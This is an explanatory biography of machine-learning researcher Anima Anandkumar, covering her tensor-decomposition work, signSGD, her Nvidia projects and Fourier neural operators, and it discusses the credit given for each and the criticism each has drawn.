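# Anima Anandkumar: career from IIT Madras and Cornell to Caltech, Nvidia and Accelerated Understanding

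## Who is Anima Anandkumar, and how did she get from IIT Madras to a tenured post at UC Irvine?

Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar is a machine-learning researcher from Mysore, in southern India. She is Bren Professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and a co-founder of Accelerated Understanding, a company that applies AI to physics and launched publicly in August 2026. She is known for two lines of work. In the early 2010s, she and four co-authors showed how to use tensors to find hidden structure in data, such as the topics in a collection of documents. Tensors are arrays of numbers that can have three or more indices, while a matrix has two. Later, at Caltech, she and her collaborators developed neural operators, which are neural networks that can stand in for slow physical simulations.

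Anandkumar lists the following degrees and posts in her CV, which she last updated in March 2025, before the company's launch.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | B.Tech, electrical engineering | Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras |
| 2009 | PhD, electrical and computer engineering | Cornell University |
| 2009–2010 | Postdoctoral associate | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
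| 2010–2016 | Assistant professor | University of California, Irvine |
| 2012 | Visiting researcher | Microsoft Research New England |
| 2016–2017 | Associate professor | University of California, Irvine |
| 2016–2018 | Principal scientist | Amazon Web Services |
| Since 2017 | Bren Professor | Caltech |
| 2018–2022 | Director of AI research | Nvidia |
| 2022–2023 | Senior director of AI research | Nvidia |

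### Sensors with small batteries

Anandkumar gave the fullest account of why she moved from one subject to the next in an interview with ACM ByteCast (2023), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery. She was looking back over two decades, and people tend to make their careers sound more orderly in hindsight, but her thesis supports most of what she said. Her parents made automotive parts, and as a child she saw program code move their machine tools, which led her to think of computing as something that acts on the physical world. In high school she learned about probability and saw it as the mathematics for a world that is "certainly not deterministic." At IIT Madras she studied electrical engineering, with a minor in theoretical computer science. She also studied statistical signal processing, which involves drawing conclusions from noisy measurements, though it wasn't required.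 By her own account, she was preparing for machine learning before many universities taught it.

She joined Lang Tong's group at Cornell in the fall of 2004. Tong worked on networks of wireless sensors, and she gives him full credit for the choice of subject. Such a network might have several hundred cheap sensors around a chemical plant, each with a radio and a battery, and one stronger computer (the "fusion center") that has to decide whether the plant is running normally. If every sensor sends in all its readings, the energy per sensor grows without limit as the network grows. Anandkumar, Tong and Yukich explained that the power a sensor needs to reach a receiver at distance d grows as d^ν, with ν between 2 and 6, so doubling the distance multiplies the power by 4 to 64.

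Anandkumar's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Algorithms for Distributed Statistical Inference* (2009), started from the observation that the fusion center does not need most of those readings. It needs only a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the decision. For a choice between two hypotheses, the log-likelihood ratio is enough. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the readings are under one hypothesis than under the other. Because neighboring sensors have correlated readings, the ratio does not simply split into one term per sensor. Anandkumar modeled the correlations as a Markov random field, a graph in which each reading is independent of all the rest once its neighbors' readings are known. The ratio is then a sum of terms, one for each cluster of mutually linked sensors. One sensor in a cluster can therefore collect its neighbors' readings,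 compute the term, and pass on a single number, and sensors further along the route add these numbers together.

When the graph links only nearby sensors, the average energy per sensor stays below a fixed limit however large the network grows. She also showed that this saving disappears when every reading depends directly on every other.

Another chapter used the radio channel for part of the computation. Engineers usually give each sensor its own slot to avoid interference. Anandkumar instead gave each possible reading its own slot, so the signals from all sensors with the same reading overlap, and the strength of the combined signal shows roughly how many there are. The bandwidth needed therefore depends on the number of possible readings, and adding sensors doesn't increase it. How well this works depends on whether the overlapping signals reinforce or cancel one another. When they tend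 to cancel, there is a limit to how many sensors should transmit at once.

### From known graphs to hidden variables

In her thesis, Anandkumar assumed that every sensor already had the graph of correlations. In practice somebody has to learn that graph from data. The question of how to describe very many related variables at once led her to probabilistic graphical models, the wider family that includes Markov random fields, and to Alan Willsky, who ran the Stochastic Systems Group at MIT. She arrived there in the fall of 2008, while still a Cornell student, and stayed on for a postdoctoral year, so she spent about twice as long at MIT as her CV suggests. She closed the thesis with a plan for scalable learning from "high dimensional data," which is largely what she worked on next.

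Her work at MIT led to a 2011 paper with Willsky, Myung Choi and Vincent Tan on learning latent tree models, which are tree-shaped graphs in which some variables are unmeasured. These are latent variable models, statistical models that use unseen quantities to explain observed data. She had already moved to Irvine in 2010 as an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science.

She used Twitter to explain to ACM ByteCast how hidden variables led to tensors. New topics and slang appear all the time, so nobody can label the topics in advance, and an algorithm has to find them from the words alone. The traditional approach was to count how often pairs of words occur together and decompose the resulting matrix. She gave a toy example of why pairs may not be enough. "Apple" in a tweet could mean the fruit or the company. The meaning is still unclear if the tweet also contains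 "orange," which is a company name too, but if "banana" appears as well, the tweet is almost certainly about fruit.

The illustration is good, though it slightly understates the problem. It shows that a triple of words carries more evidence than a pair, but the deeper problem with pairs, which she called one of "identifiability," remains even with unlimited data.

Suppose that documents contain only two words, "goal" and "vote," and that each document has one topic. Sport accounts for 64% of documents and uses "goal" 72.5% of the time. Politics accounts for 36% and uses "goal" 10% of the time. If you draw two words from a random document, the chance that both are "goal" is 0.64 × 0.725² + 0.36 × 0.1² = 0.34. In a second collection, the two topics are equally common and use "goal" 80% and 20% of the time, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2², also 0.34. Both collections also have a 0.34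 chance of two "votes" and a 0.16 chance of each mixed order. You therefore couldn't tell them apart from pairs, however many documents you read, but you could from triples, because the chance of three "goals" is 0.244 in the first collection and 0.260 in the second.

### How the tensor method works

*Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (2012) describes the general method. Anandkumar wrote it with Rong Ge, Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Matus Telgarsky. Much of the collaboration took place at Microsoft Research New England, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Hsu was a postdoctoral researcher and Anandkumar, Ge and Telgarsky were visitors.

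(The dates of her visits vary with the source. Her CV has 2012 only, while Caltech's *Teaching Machines How to Learn*, an interview from when she joined the faculty, has 2012 and 2014. The interview is much closer to the events, and a short second visit is an easy thing to drop from a CV, so 2014 is probably right as well. The same interview turns her B.Tech into a "B.S.," which matters less.)

In the simplest version, each document has one topic, and the k topics occur with probabilities w₁, w₂, …, w_k. Topic i has a list μᵢ containing the probability of each word in the vocabulary, and a document's words are drawn independently from its topic's list. The aim is to recover the w's and μ's from the words alone.

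Start with M₂, the table of probabilities for every ordered pair of words, and M₃, the three-way table for every ordered triple. Because words are independent once the topic is fixed, both tables have a simple form:

M₂ = Σ wᵢ μᵢ⊗μᵢ

M₃ = Σ wᵢ μᵢ⊗μᵢ⊗μᵢ

The symbol ⊗ means "multiply every entry by every entry," so μᵢ⊗μᵢ is the pair table that topic i would produce by itself. Anyone with enough documents can estimate M₂ and M₃ by counting. The remaining task, called tensor decomposition, is to break M₃ into its k simple parts. This is intractable for tensors in general but manageable if the parts are at right angles to one another, which lists of word probabilities usually are not.

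Whitening fixes this with a linear change of coordinates W, computed from M₂ alone, that turns M₂ into the identity matrix (WᵀM₂W = I). In the sport-and-politics example, whitening (together with a rescaling of each topic by √wᵢ) sends sport to (0.8, 0.6) and politics to (0.6, −0.8), which are perpendicular unit vectors. But the topics of the second collection also land on a perpendicular pair, at roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Every perpendicular pair of unit vectors in the plane gives the same identity matrix, so the pair counts in M₂ narrow the answer to a set of perpendicular directions but don't determine how that set is rotated.

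M₃ does fix the rotation. After the same change of coordinates it becomes a tensor T = Σ λᵢ vᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗vᵢ, where the vᵢ are the whitened topics and each eigenvalue λᵢ equals 1/√wᵢ. To find one of the vᵢ, pick a random unit vector v and repeat a single step:

v ← T(I,v,v) / ‖T(I,v,v)‖

T(I,v,v) means combining T with v along two of T's three indices, which leaves a vector, and the division rescales that vector to length one. The effect is easiest to see if we describe v by its components along the whitened topics, although the algorithm has no access to that description. Each step squares each component and multiplies it by the corresponding eigenvalue. Squaring widens the gap between large and small components.

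For topics of weight 0.64 and 0.36, the eigenvalues are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.6 = 1.667. Suppose the starting vector is (0.90, 0.44). Squaring each component and multiplying it by its eigenvalue gives (1.01, 0.32), which rescales to (0.95, 0.30). The next step gives (0.99, 0.13), and after one more the second component is about 0.02, so the vector has converged on sport. The eigenvalue 1.25 gives the topic's weight, 1/1.25² = 0.64, and reversing the whitening gives its word list, 72.5% "goal" and 27.5% "vote." The algorithm then subtracts this part from T and starts again to find politics.

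The starting vector determines which topic the iteration finds first. It finds the topic with the largest product of eigenvalue and component, which here is sport, at 1.25 × 0.90 = 1.13 against 1.667 × 0.44 = 0.73 for politics. This is not always the nearest topic, because rarer topics have larger eigenvalues. From (0.75, 0.66), which is nearer to sport, the iteration ends at politics. At a balance point between the two, the vector stays put, but the slightest change sends it to one topic or the other. Anandkumar and colleagues proved that almost every starting point leads to a true topic.

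### What the guarantee needs, and whose idea it was

That proof is for the exact tensor. Real counts contain noise, and a noisy tensor may have no exact decomposition into perpendicular parts. The paper's main theorem therefore covers a more robust version of the algorithm, which tries many random starts and keeps the best. If the noise has size at most ε, and ε is small enough relative to the smallest eigenvalue divided by the number of topics, then with high probability every recovered eigenvalue is within 5ε of the truth and every direction within 8ε/λᵢ. If ε = 0.01 is small enough in the example, the eigenvalue for sport lies between 1.20 and 1.30, and the topic's weight between about 0.59 and 0.69. The errors also don't accumulate as the algorithm subtracts one topic after another, although a naive analysis would have predicted that they do and ruling this out took some work.

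A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives M₃ a trillion entries, but the algorithm doesn't need to build it. It can work directly from each document's word counts, and after whitening the tensor is only k × k × k.

Such a guarantee was appealing because the standard method of the time, expectation-maximization, can get stuck at a poor answer as it alternates between guessing the hidden variables and refitting the model. The tensor method requires the topics to be linearly independent, so that no topic's word list is a weighted combination of the others', and every topic to have some weight. It also requires enough data to bring ε down, and documents that really come from the model. Real documents never quite do, since writers do not pick words independently of one another. The paper has no theorem for this case, but it reports that in topic modeling a wrong model did affect convergence, yet results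 could be "very reasonable" after a dozen or so iterations.

With corrections to M₂ and M₃, the same algebra also works for mixtures of bell curves and for latent Dirichlet allocation, a popular model in which a document blends several topics. It also works for hidden Markov models, where an unseen state changes over time. The paper's contribution was to put these cases into one form and analyze an algorithm that works for all of them.

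Rashmi Mohan, the host of ACM ByteCast, told Anandkumar that people often credit her with inventing the use of tensor algorithms on large data sets. Anandkumar answered mostly with "we," and the history in the 2012 paper supports sharing the credit. Psychologists were using tensor decompositions in the 1940s, Joseph Chang applied one to hidden-state models in 1996, and Lieven De Lathauwer and colleagues had described the power iteration by 2000. The formula for M₂ and M₃ came from an earlier 2012 paper that she wrote with Hsu and Kakade. The later paper lists its five authors alphabetically, so her name coming first is not evidence of what she contributed.

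### Tenure, and the arrival of deep learning

Anandkumar and colleagues published the journal version in 2014, and she spent much of her remaining time at Irvine extending it. *Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin, 2015) gave guarantees for models with more hidden dimensions than observed ones, which the original independence condition rules out. Other papers made the decomposition faster or adapted it to streaming data. In 2016, with Kamyar Azizzadenesheli, later a frequent co-author on neural operators, she applied the same kind of method to reinforcement learning for an agent that cannot fully observe the state of its world. She had won several early-career prizes by then, and that year Irvine promoted her to associate professor with tenure. She also started at Amazon in 2016, and left Irvine for Caltech in 2017.

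Meanwhile, Anandkumar was moving to deep learning along with the rest of the field. She tried to extend the guarantees to neural networks. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning*, a 2017 survey, cites her paper on "guaranteed training of neural networks using tensor methods." She told ACM ByteCast that there were things in deep learning that researchers could not analyze rigorously, "but that doesn't mean they don't work." She told Caltech that theorists are pessimistic because they can always find a worst case, while practitioners run the most basic algorithm and tune it until it performs.

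The conditions of the tensor method suggest a further reason, though this is an inference and not something she has said in those interviews. Someone first has to specify the model, including the number of topics and the assumption that word order does not matter. The algorithm then finds the best values for that model, and it can do no better than the model allows. A deep network needs far less specified in advance. It learns its own internal description of the data, including word order, and in practice it kept improving with more data and computing power, which mattered more to most users than a proof.

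Anandkumar kept working with tensors, but they played a more modest role in her research. With Jean Kossaifi and others, she released TensorLy, a Python library for tensor computations. In 2019, she and co-authors from industry described a cloud service for topic modeling built on spectral methods, the same family of methods as her Irvine work. Most of her later tensor papers are about neural networks and use decomposition to shrink a large array of learned weights into a few small factors. A 2024 paper does this to a Fourier neural operator, the best-known of the physics networks from her Caltech years.

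## What did she do at Amazon and Nvidia?

Anandkumar's first job in industry was at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. She joined in November 2016 as a principal scientist for deep learning. AWS's *In the Research Spotlight*, a profile from the spring of 2017, describes what she hoped to do there. She wanted to take the guesswork out of large machine-learning jobs, so that customers could run them without being experts in machine learning, programming and their own field all at once. A product marketing manager wrote the profile, and it is loose with dates. (It makes her an associate professor from 2010, although Irvine only promoted her in 2016, and it starts her Caltech job in the fall of 2018, a year later than her CV does.)

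### MXNet and SageMaker

MXNet is an open-source library for building and training neural networks. *Deep learning that's easy to implement and easy to scale* (Lorica, 2017), an interview with Anandkumar, traced it to a research project at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington. Neither she nor Amazon created it. The AWS profile describes her own MXNet work as plans for more functions and for algorithms that process text, images and other kinds of data together. Some later biographies report these plans as things she did.

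Her work explaining MXNet to other people is better documented. She gave talks on it in Seattle and San Jose in early 2017. In Experian's *Deep Learning Demystified w/ Dr. Anima Anandkumar @Caltech*, she described a large deep-learning workshop she had just held in India and the tutorials AWS was publishing for MXNet and its programming interface, Gluon. She told Lorica that MXNet ran at 90% efficiency when spread over several processors and machines, which matters to customers who rent them. She was promoting her employer's product, so the figure needs some caution.

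She also said that cuBLAS 8.0, Nvidia's version of the standard linear-algebra library BLAS, included extensions for tensors that she and her co-authors had defined. Deep-learning programs spend much of their time on tensor contractions, the tensor equivalent of matrix multiplication. Programs usually use BLAS for this work, but its routines go no further than multiplying two matrices.

When Anandkumar left in 2018, Packt Hub, a technology news site, credited her with the "design, development, and launch" of SageMaker, the AWS service for training and running machine-learning models. That is a lot to credit to one person, since AWS was hiring a team of AI specialists at the time. Alex Smola had joined as a director three months before her, according to AWS's *In the Research Spotlight*.

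In a farewell blog post that Packt Hub quoted, she made the smaller and more believable claim that she had built topic modeling for SageMaker and for Comprehend, the AWS text-analysis service, from her academic research on tensor decompositions. This work turned the Irvine method into a product, and she called it "a big highlight for me." She also said it ran several times faster than any open-source alternative. According to the article, SageMaker helped AWS's machine-learning user base grow by more than 250% in a year, but no evidence links that growth to topic modeling in particular.

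### signSGD: one bit instead of 32

Her most lasting research from her time at Amazon is probably signSGD, a way to train a neural network on many machines while exchanging less data between them.

A network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the network's error would change with each weight. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a machine estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and moves every weight slightly against it. When several machines share the training, each computes a gradient from its own examples, and they must combine these gradients before taking the next step. For a network with 100 million weights at 32 bits each, every machine sends 400 megabytes and receives another 400 at each step.

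Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, threw away everything except the sign of each entry. A machine sends +1 or −1 for each weight, a server counts the votes, and the majority sign goes back to all the machines:

x ← x − δ · sign( Σ sign(gₘ) )

Here x is the list of weights, gₘ is the gradient from machine m, and δ is the step size. Every weight moves by δ, whether its gradient is large or small. The 400 megabytes become 12.5 megabytes in each direction.

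Jeremy Bernstein, who like Anandkumar had posts at both Caltech and Amazon, was the paper's first author, and she was the last. An algorithm called RPROP had already used gradient signs in 1993, and engineers had trained networks with one-bit gradients by 2014. The new parts were a convergence theory for problems like training neural networks, and a vote that also compresses the data sent back to the machines.

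This works because the sign is most likely to be wrong when the true gradient is small compared with the noise, and a mistake then does little harm. Voting also makes errors less likely. Suppose the noise has a single peak and is symmetric around the true value. If the true gradient is as large as the typical noise, one machine gets the sign right at least 79% of the time, and a vote of 15 independent machines is right more than 99% of the time. If the gradient is a tenth as large as the noise, those figures fall to 53% and 59%, but that is still better than guessing, and the errors average out over many steps.

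Under that assumption about the noise, Bernstein and colleagues proved this bound for majority voting:

G² ≤ (1/√N) · [ √‖L‖₁ · (f₀ − f\* + ½) + (2/√M) · ‖σ‖₁ ]²

G is the expected size of the gradient, averaged over the run. N is the number of gradient estimates per machine, and M is the number of machines. ‖L‖₁ measures how sharply the error surface curves, f₀ − f\* is the most that the error could fall, and ‖σ‖₁ is the total noise. As N grows, G shrinks toward zero at the same rate as for ordinary SGD. Sixteen machines cut the noise term to a quarter, as they do with full-precision SGD. So, in theory, the compression doesn't worsen how the error scales with data or machines.

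A gradient of zero only means that the network has reached a flat spot, which need not be the best answer, though the usual SGD theory has the same limit. The proof also requires batches as large as the number of steps, while the experiments used small ones. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues later removed the large-batch requirement for a single machine in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018), again assuming symmetric noise with one peak.

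The condition on the noise matters because the vote can fail without it. If an entry of the gradient is 50 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, its average is 4.1, so the true sign is plus. But each machine votes minus 90% of the time, and adding machines makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Averaging 30 such readings before taking the sign gives the right sign about 96% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues plotted the noise for randomly chosen weights in real image networks, and it looked close to symmetric with a single peak.

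### How much it saved, and what became of it

In the first paper, the team tested Signum, their version of signSGD with momentum, which takes the sign of a running average of recent gradients. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, Signum matched Adam, the most popular alternative to SGD, but its accuracy was about 2% below that of well-tuned SGD.

Bernstein was the main contributor to the second paper's theory and Jiawei Zhao to its large experiments. On 7 to 15 rented AWS machines, majority voting finished the ImageNet job about 25% sooner than SGD, with slightly lower accuracy. The speedup was far below a factor of 32 because communication, including the time to pack and unpack the bits, was often only about four times faster, and the machines still had to do the same computing. On a language-modeling task, Signum went through the data three times as fast as Adam but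 learned less from each pass, and after two hours they were about level.

Voting also made training more robust to faulty machines. In ordinary SGD, one broken machine can ruin the model by sending an enormous number, but with voting, it gets only one vote per weight. Bernstein and colleagues made three of seven machines send the opposite of their true signs, and the network still learned, although they had to lower the step size to keep training stable.

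The main theoretical reply came quickly. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, built simple problems on which signSGD never reaches the answer. One of them has just two weights and no noise:

f(x₁, x₂) = ε|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with ε between 0 and 1

If the weights start at (1, 1), the two entries of the gradient always have opposite signs, so one weight rises by exactly as much as the other falls. Their sum stays at 2 whatever the step size, so the weights never reach the minimum at (0, 0). This function has sharp creases, which the assumptions in *signSGD* rule out, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. But they also found smooth functions where the method fails when it uses one training example at a time.

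They had each machine store the part of the gradient lost in rounding and add it to the next gradient before rounding again. They also scaled the signs to restore some information about the gradient's size. They proved that, with these changes, the method converges at the same rate as SGD, without assuming symmetric noise. This version is probably the right starting point for anyone who mainly wants to save bandwidth.

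The descendants of signSGD are used for a different reason. Without its memory of past gradients, Adam would divide each gradient by its absolute value, leaving only the sign, so a theory of sign-based methods also partly explains Adam. Sign-based methods also need less memory, because they store one running average where Adam stores two. *OmniOpt* (2026), a survey of optimizers, treats signSGD as the starting point of its family and Lion, a later method, as the main member for training language models. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) presents a proof and language-model experiments that favor sign-based methods over AdamW, the common modern form of Adam, when extreme gradients are frequent.

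Signum itself has a more mixed record. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Semenov, Pagliardini and Martin Jaggi, who also co-wrote the 2019 critique, compared 11 methods over some 2,900 training runs. Signum and Lion did poorly with small batches and improved greatly with batches eight times larger, but neither was the best method overall. The improvement fits the 2018 theory, since a larger batch means less noise and fewer wrong signs.

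### The lab in Santa Clara

Nvidia, whose chips most AI researchers were already using, hired Anandkumar in 2018 as director of machine-learning research. NVIDIA (2018) announced on November 29 that she would lead a new laboratory for core AI research in Santa Clara, California. The laboratory reported to Bill Dally, the chief scientist, as did labs led by Sanja Fidler in Toronto, Gal Chechik in Israel and Dieter Fox in Seattle. She kept her chair at Caltech.

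Deep learning ran on linear algebra, she said, and she wanted to know whether Nvidia's chips could do "truly tensor-algebraic techniques" instead, an aim that followed directly from her earlier work. Her later publications only partly follow that plan. A 2022 paper with Dally, about training networks with low-precision numbers stored as logarithms, is close to her original hardware questions, but much of the rest is about robots, image generation and science.

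She told ACM ByteCast that she wished she chose problems systematically, but that most projects began with a conversation, often with a scientist who wanted to know whether machine learning could help. Her recurring co-authors from these years include Yuke Zhu and Linxi Fan on robots and agents, and Weili Nie and Arash Vahdat on generative models.

One of the robot projects was VIMA, which she described to ACM ByteCast in 2023. A user could give a robot arm an instruction that mixed words and pictures, such as to rearrange chess pieces to match an image, and the robot could handle some tasks it had not trained on. A few years earlier, she used to say in talks that a robot could do a backflip but a dog was much better at learning new tricks. By 2023 she thought this was changing fast.

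### Minecraft agents and a language model for genomes

Three of Anandkumar's projects with Fan, Zhu and others used language models to direct agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions. The earliest listed in her CV, MineDojo (2022), used knowledge from the internet to train agents for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things with no fixed goal.

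Voyager, with Guanzhi Wang as first author, used a language model to control a Minecraft character. The model proposes a task and writes a short program to carry it out. The program runs in the game, and any errors go back to the model, which tries again. Once a program works, the system stores it as a skill that later programs can use, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to make a pickaxe again each time it goes mining. The agent learns by storing these programs, so the language model doesn't need to be retrained.

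Eureka, a paper with Yecheng Jason Ma as first author, uses a language model to write code for reward functions. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward function to score its behavior, and people find good ones hard to write.

Both papers appeared in their final form in 2024. Language-model agents now usually work by writing code, running it and using the error messages to fix it, mostly on real software rather than in Minecraft.

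GenSLMs (2022) applied language models to biology. Arvind Ramanathan's team at Argonne National Laboratory led the work, and Anandkumar was one of many co-authors. The researchers trained the models on genetic sequences, much as others train them on sentences, and used the models to study how the virus that causes COVID-19 was evolving. The paper won a prize for supercomputing research on the pandemic.

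### Huang's encouragement, and her departure

Of her Nvidia projects, the one on physics mattered most for her later career. An early version predicted the weather much faster than conventional simulation, using the neural operators that her group was developing at Caltech. In 2021, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented this work at GTC, the company's annual conference.

Dastin reports Anandkumar's account of Huang's reaction in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, a Reuters article from August 2026. "He just got so excited," she said. When she remarked that AI could eat the lunch of physics theorists, Huang replied, "I want it to eat all their lunches." She also credits him with encouraging her to pursue the idea behind her company. She was launching the company the day the article appeared, so she had an incentive to tell the story favorably, but the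 conference presentation shows that Huang's interest was real.

Nvidia promoted her to senior director in 2022, and she left in 2023, probably in the second half of the year. Her CV gives only the years, but in the ACM ByteCast interview, which she gave before that summer's machine-learning conferences, she still spoke of Nvidia as a place where she worked. Neither her CV nor Dastin gives a reason for her departure, and the dates alone don't show that it was connected with the company she later founded.

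Many biographies of her are out of date. In December 2025, the Simons Foundation's *Anima Anandkumar* page still listed her as Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, although she had left about two years earlier and had moved to a more senior title before leaving.

### From NIPS to NeurIPS

Anandkumar led a petition to change the abbreviation of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the main meetings in machine learning, which researchers had called NIPS for decades. Critics objected that "nips" is slang for nipples and an ethnic slur against Japanese people, and that sexist jokes about the name made the field less welcoming to women. The obvious argument for keeping it was that the name was familiar and nobody had intended the double meaning. The organizers switched to NeurIPS. GeekWire, a technology news site, later dated the decision to 2019, but NVIDIA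 was already using the new name in November 2018.

In December 2020, Pedro Domingos, a retired University of Washington professor, objected on Twitter to ethics reviews of conference papers. GeekWire reported that he and Anandkumar had a long exchange, in which the renaming came up again. She then posted a public apology on her blog and said she had deactivated her Twitter account "in the interest of my safety."

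## What are neural operators, and what has she built with them at Caltech?

Anandkumar kept her Bren chair at Caltech throughout her years at Nvidia. She and Yisong Yue, another machine-learning professor there, started AI for Science, a Caltech initiative that brings machine-learning researchers together with scientists from other fields. Her CV includes papers with Yue on landing drones, flying them in strong winds and classifying enzymes. Her best-known work at Caltech, though, is on neural operators.

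Neural operators are mostly used on partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate how a quantity changes in space and in time, and which describe fluids, heat and waves. A conventional solver divides space into a grid, advances the solution in small steps, and starts from scratch for every new case. A neural network can instead learn from solved cases to predict the solution directly, which makes it a surrogate model, a fast substitute for the simulation. But an ordinary network works on a fixed list of numbers, which ties it to the grid it trained on. A neural operator learns a map from one function to another, such as from today's wind field to tomorrow's. It accepts input on any grid and can give output at any point.

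### Seven authors, and an earlier method from Brown

Anandkumar and six co-authors introduced the name in *Neural Operator* (2020), and the same seven published the Fourier neural operator (FNO) that October. They didn't state who did what on the FNO, but their other work gives a fair idea. Zongyi Li, a Caltech student, was the first author of both papers and of many later ones. Andrew Stuart is an applied mathematician, Kaushik Bhattacharya works on the mechanics of materials, and Nikola Kovachki was Stuart's student. Those three had already developed a method for learning maps between functions, without Anandkumar. Burigede Liu also came from mechanics, and later led a paper on learned models of materials under impact. Kamyar Azizzadenesheli had worked with Anandkumar on reinforcement learning since her Irvine years. Anandkumar was the last author, which is usually the senior supervisor's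 place.

Some of her biographies say that she "invented" neural operators, but she had six co-authors, and an earlier method, DeepONet, also learns maps between functions. Lu Lu, Pengzhan Jin and George Karniadakis, at Brown University, released it in 2019. One of its two networks takes the input function's values at a fixed set of points, the other takes the location where the user wants an answer, and DeepONet combines their outputs. *Error estimates for DeepOnets* (Lanthaler, Mishra and Karniadakis, 2021) traces the theorem behind it to Chen and Chen in 1995. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) itself lists DeepONet among the earlier work on operators.

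Anandkumar's group answers that the original DeepONet needed its input on a fixed grid. In *Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design*, Azizzadenesheli, Kovachki and colleagues (2023) count only the later versions, which drop that restriction, as neural operators. That definition is reasonable, though it is the group's own. It seems fair to call Anandkumar a co-inventor of the FNO and of neural operators in this grid-independent sense, but saying she "invented" them without mentioning anyone else goes too far.

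### One layer, step by step

An FNO first expands the input into a longer list of numbers at each point x, which we can call v(x). In the fluid experiments below, the list had 32 entries. It then applies four layers of this form, and a small final network turns the result into the answer:

v_next(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹(R · F v)(x) )

F is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. The layer keeps only the broadest, lowest-frequency waves and multiplies them by learned weights R. F⁻¹ turns the result back into a function of position. W v(x) is a learned combination of the values at x alone, and σ is a nonlinear function, here one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

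Heat spreading around a metal ring shows why this might work. The temperature around the ring is a sum of waves, where wave k has k peaks. According to the heat equation, each wave shrinks by its own fixed factor, exp(−4π²k²κt), where κ measures how well the metal conducts heat and t is time. If κt = 0.01 (with the ring's length as the unit), the wave with one peak shrinks to 67% of its height, the one with two peaks to 21%, and the one with three to 3%. A layer with these factors in R, and without W and σ, would solve the equation almost perfectly, but an FNO has to learn the factors from examples. In a fluid the waves also affect one another, so an FNO needs the nonlinear σ and several layers.

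A wave with two peaks around the ring has two peaks whether you measure it at 64 points or 256. A grid of 64 points can represent waves with up to 32 peaks, and a grid of 256 points up to 128. Li and colleagues kept 12 frequencies in each direction for their two-dimensional problems. Both grids can represent those 12, so the same weights work on either grid.

The extra detail on the finer grid may still be wrong. The Fourier part of the layer produces nothing above the twelfth frequency, so finer detail has to come from W and σ. They can produce it. Li and colleagues found that cutting a true fluid solution off at 20 frequencies gave an error of about 2%, while their network, keeping 12 per layer, got below 1%. But training on 64 points never compares the network's waves of more than 32 peaks with a correct answer.

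Aliasing is another, subtler problem. Squaring, a simple nonlinear function, turns a wave with 20 peaks into one with 40. On 64 points, a wave with 40 peaks looks exactly like one with 24 because the grid is too coarse, but 256 points are enough to tell them apart. The later layers therefore get a different input on the finer grid from the one they trained on.

### The fluid test, and a stronger opponent

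Li and colleagues' hardest test used the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. They gave the network data on how a fluid was swirling up to time 10, and it had to predict the swirling at later times. Lower viscosity makes the flow more turbulent and harder to predict, so they used shorter forecasts at lower viscosities. They trained and ran all the networks on a 64 × 64 grid.

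| Viscosity | Forecast to time | Training examples | Error of the better FNO version | Error of the best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.0001 | 30 | 1,000 | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| 0.0001 | 30 | 10,000 | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 1,000 | 15.6% | 19.8% |

The FNO won every time, though an error of 15% is large by the standards of numerical simulation.

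On a 256 × 256 grid, the FNO took 0.005 seconds, while a pseudo-spectral solver, a conventional method that also uses Fourier transforms, took 2.2 seconds. The FNO was therefore 440 times as fast, which Li and colleagues round up in the abstract to "up to three orders of magnitude." They then used both methods to work backward from sparse, noisy measurements to the fluid's starting state, which took 30,000 runs. The answers were almost the same, but the FNO took 2.5 minutes and the solver took over 18 hours. Generating the training data and training the network had taken another 12 hours, so the time saved on a first problem was modest, and the larger savings come from reusing the network.

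McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, argued that such speedups usually come from comparing against a weak conventional solver. A conventional solver can always run faster by being less accurate, so timing a very accurate solver against a less accurate network makes little sense. They asked for comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against an efficient method. Of 76 papers claiming that machine learning beat a conventional solver on a fluid-related equation, 60 broke at least one of these rules.

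The FNO paper was the most cited of the 76. McGreivy and Hakim reran its comparison using a different conventional method on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, each holding a curved piece of the solution. The FNO's speed advantage fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold, and the FNO still had the benefit of a graphics processor (GPU), while the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

This affects whether training a network is worthwhile. With the original timings, the network makes up for the 12 hours of preparation after about 20,000 runs. If the solver were only seven times slower than the network, that would take about 1.4 million runs, though a faster solver would also produce the training data more quickly.

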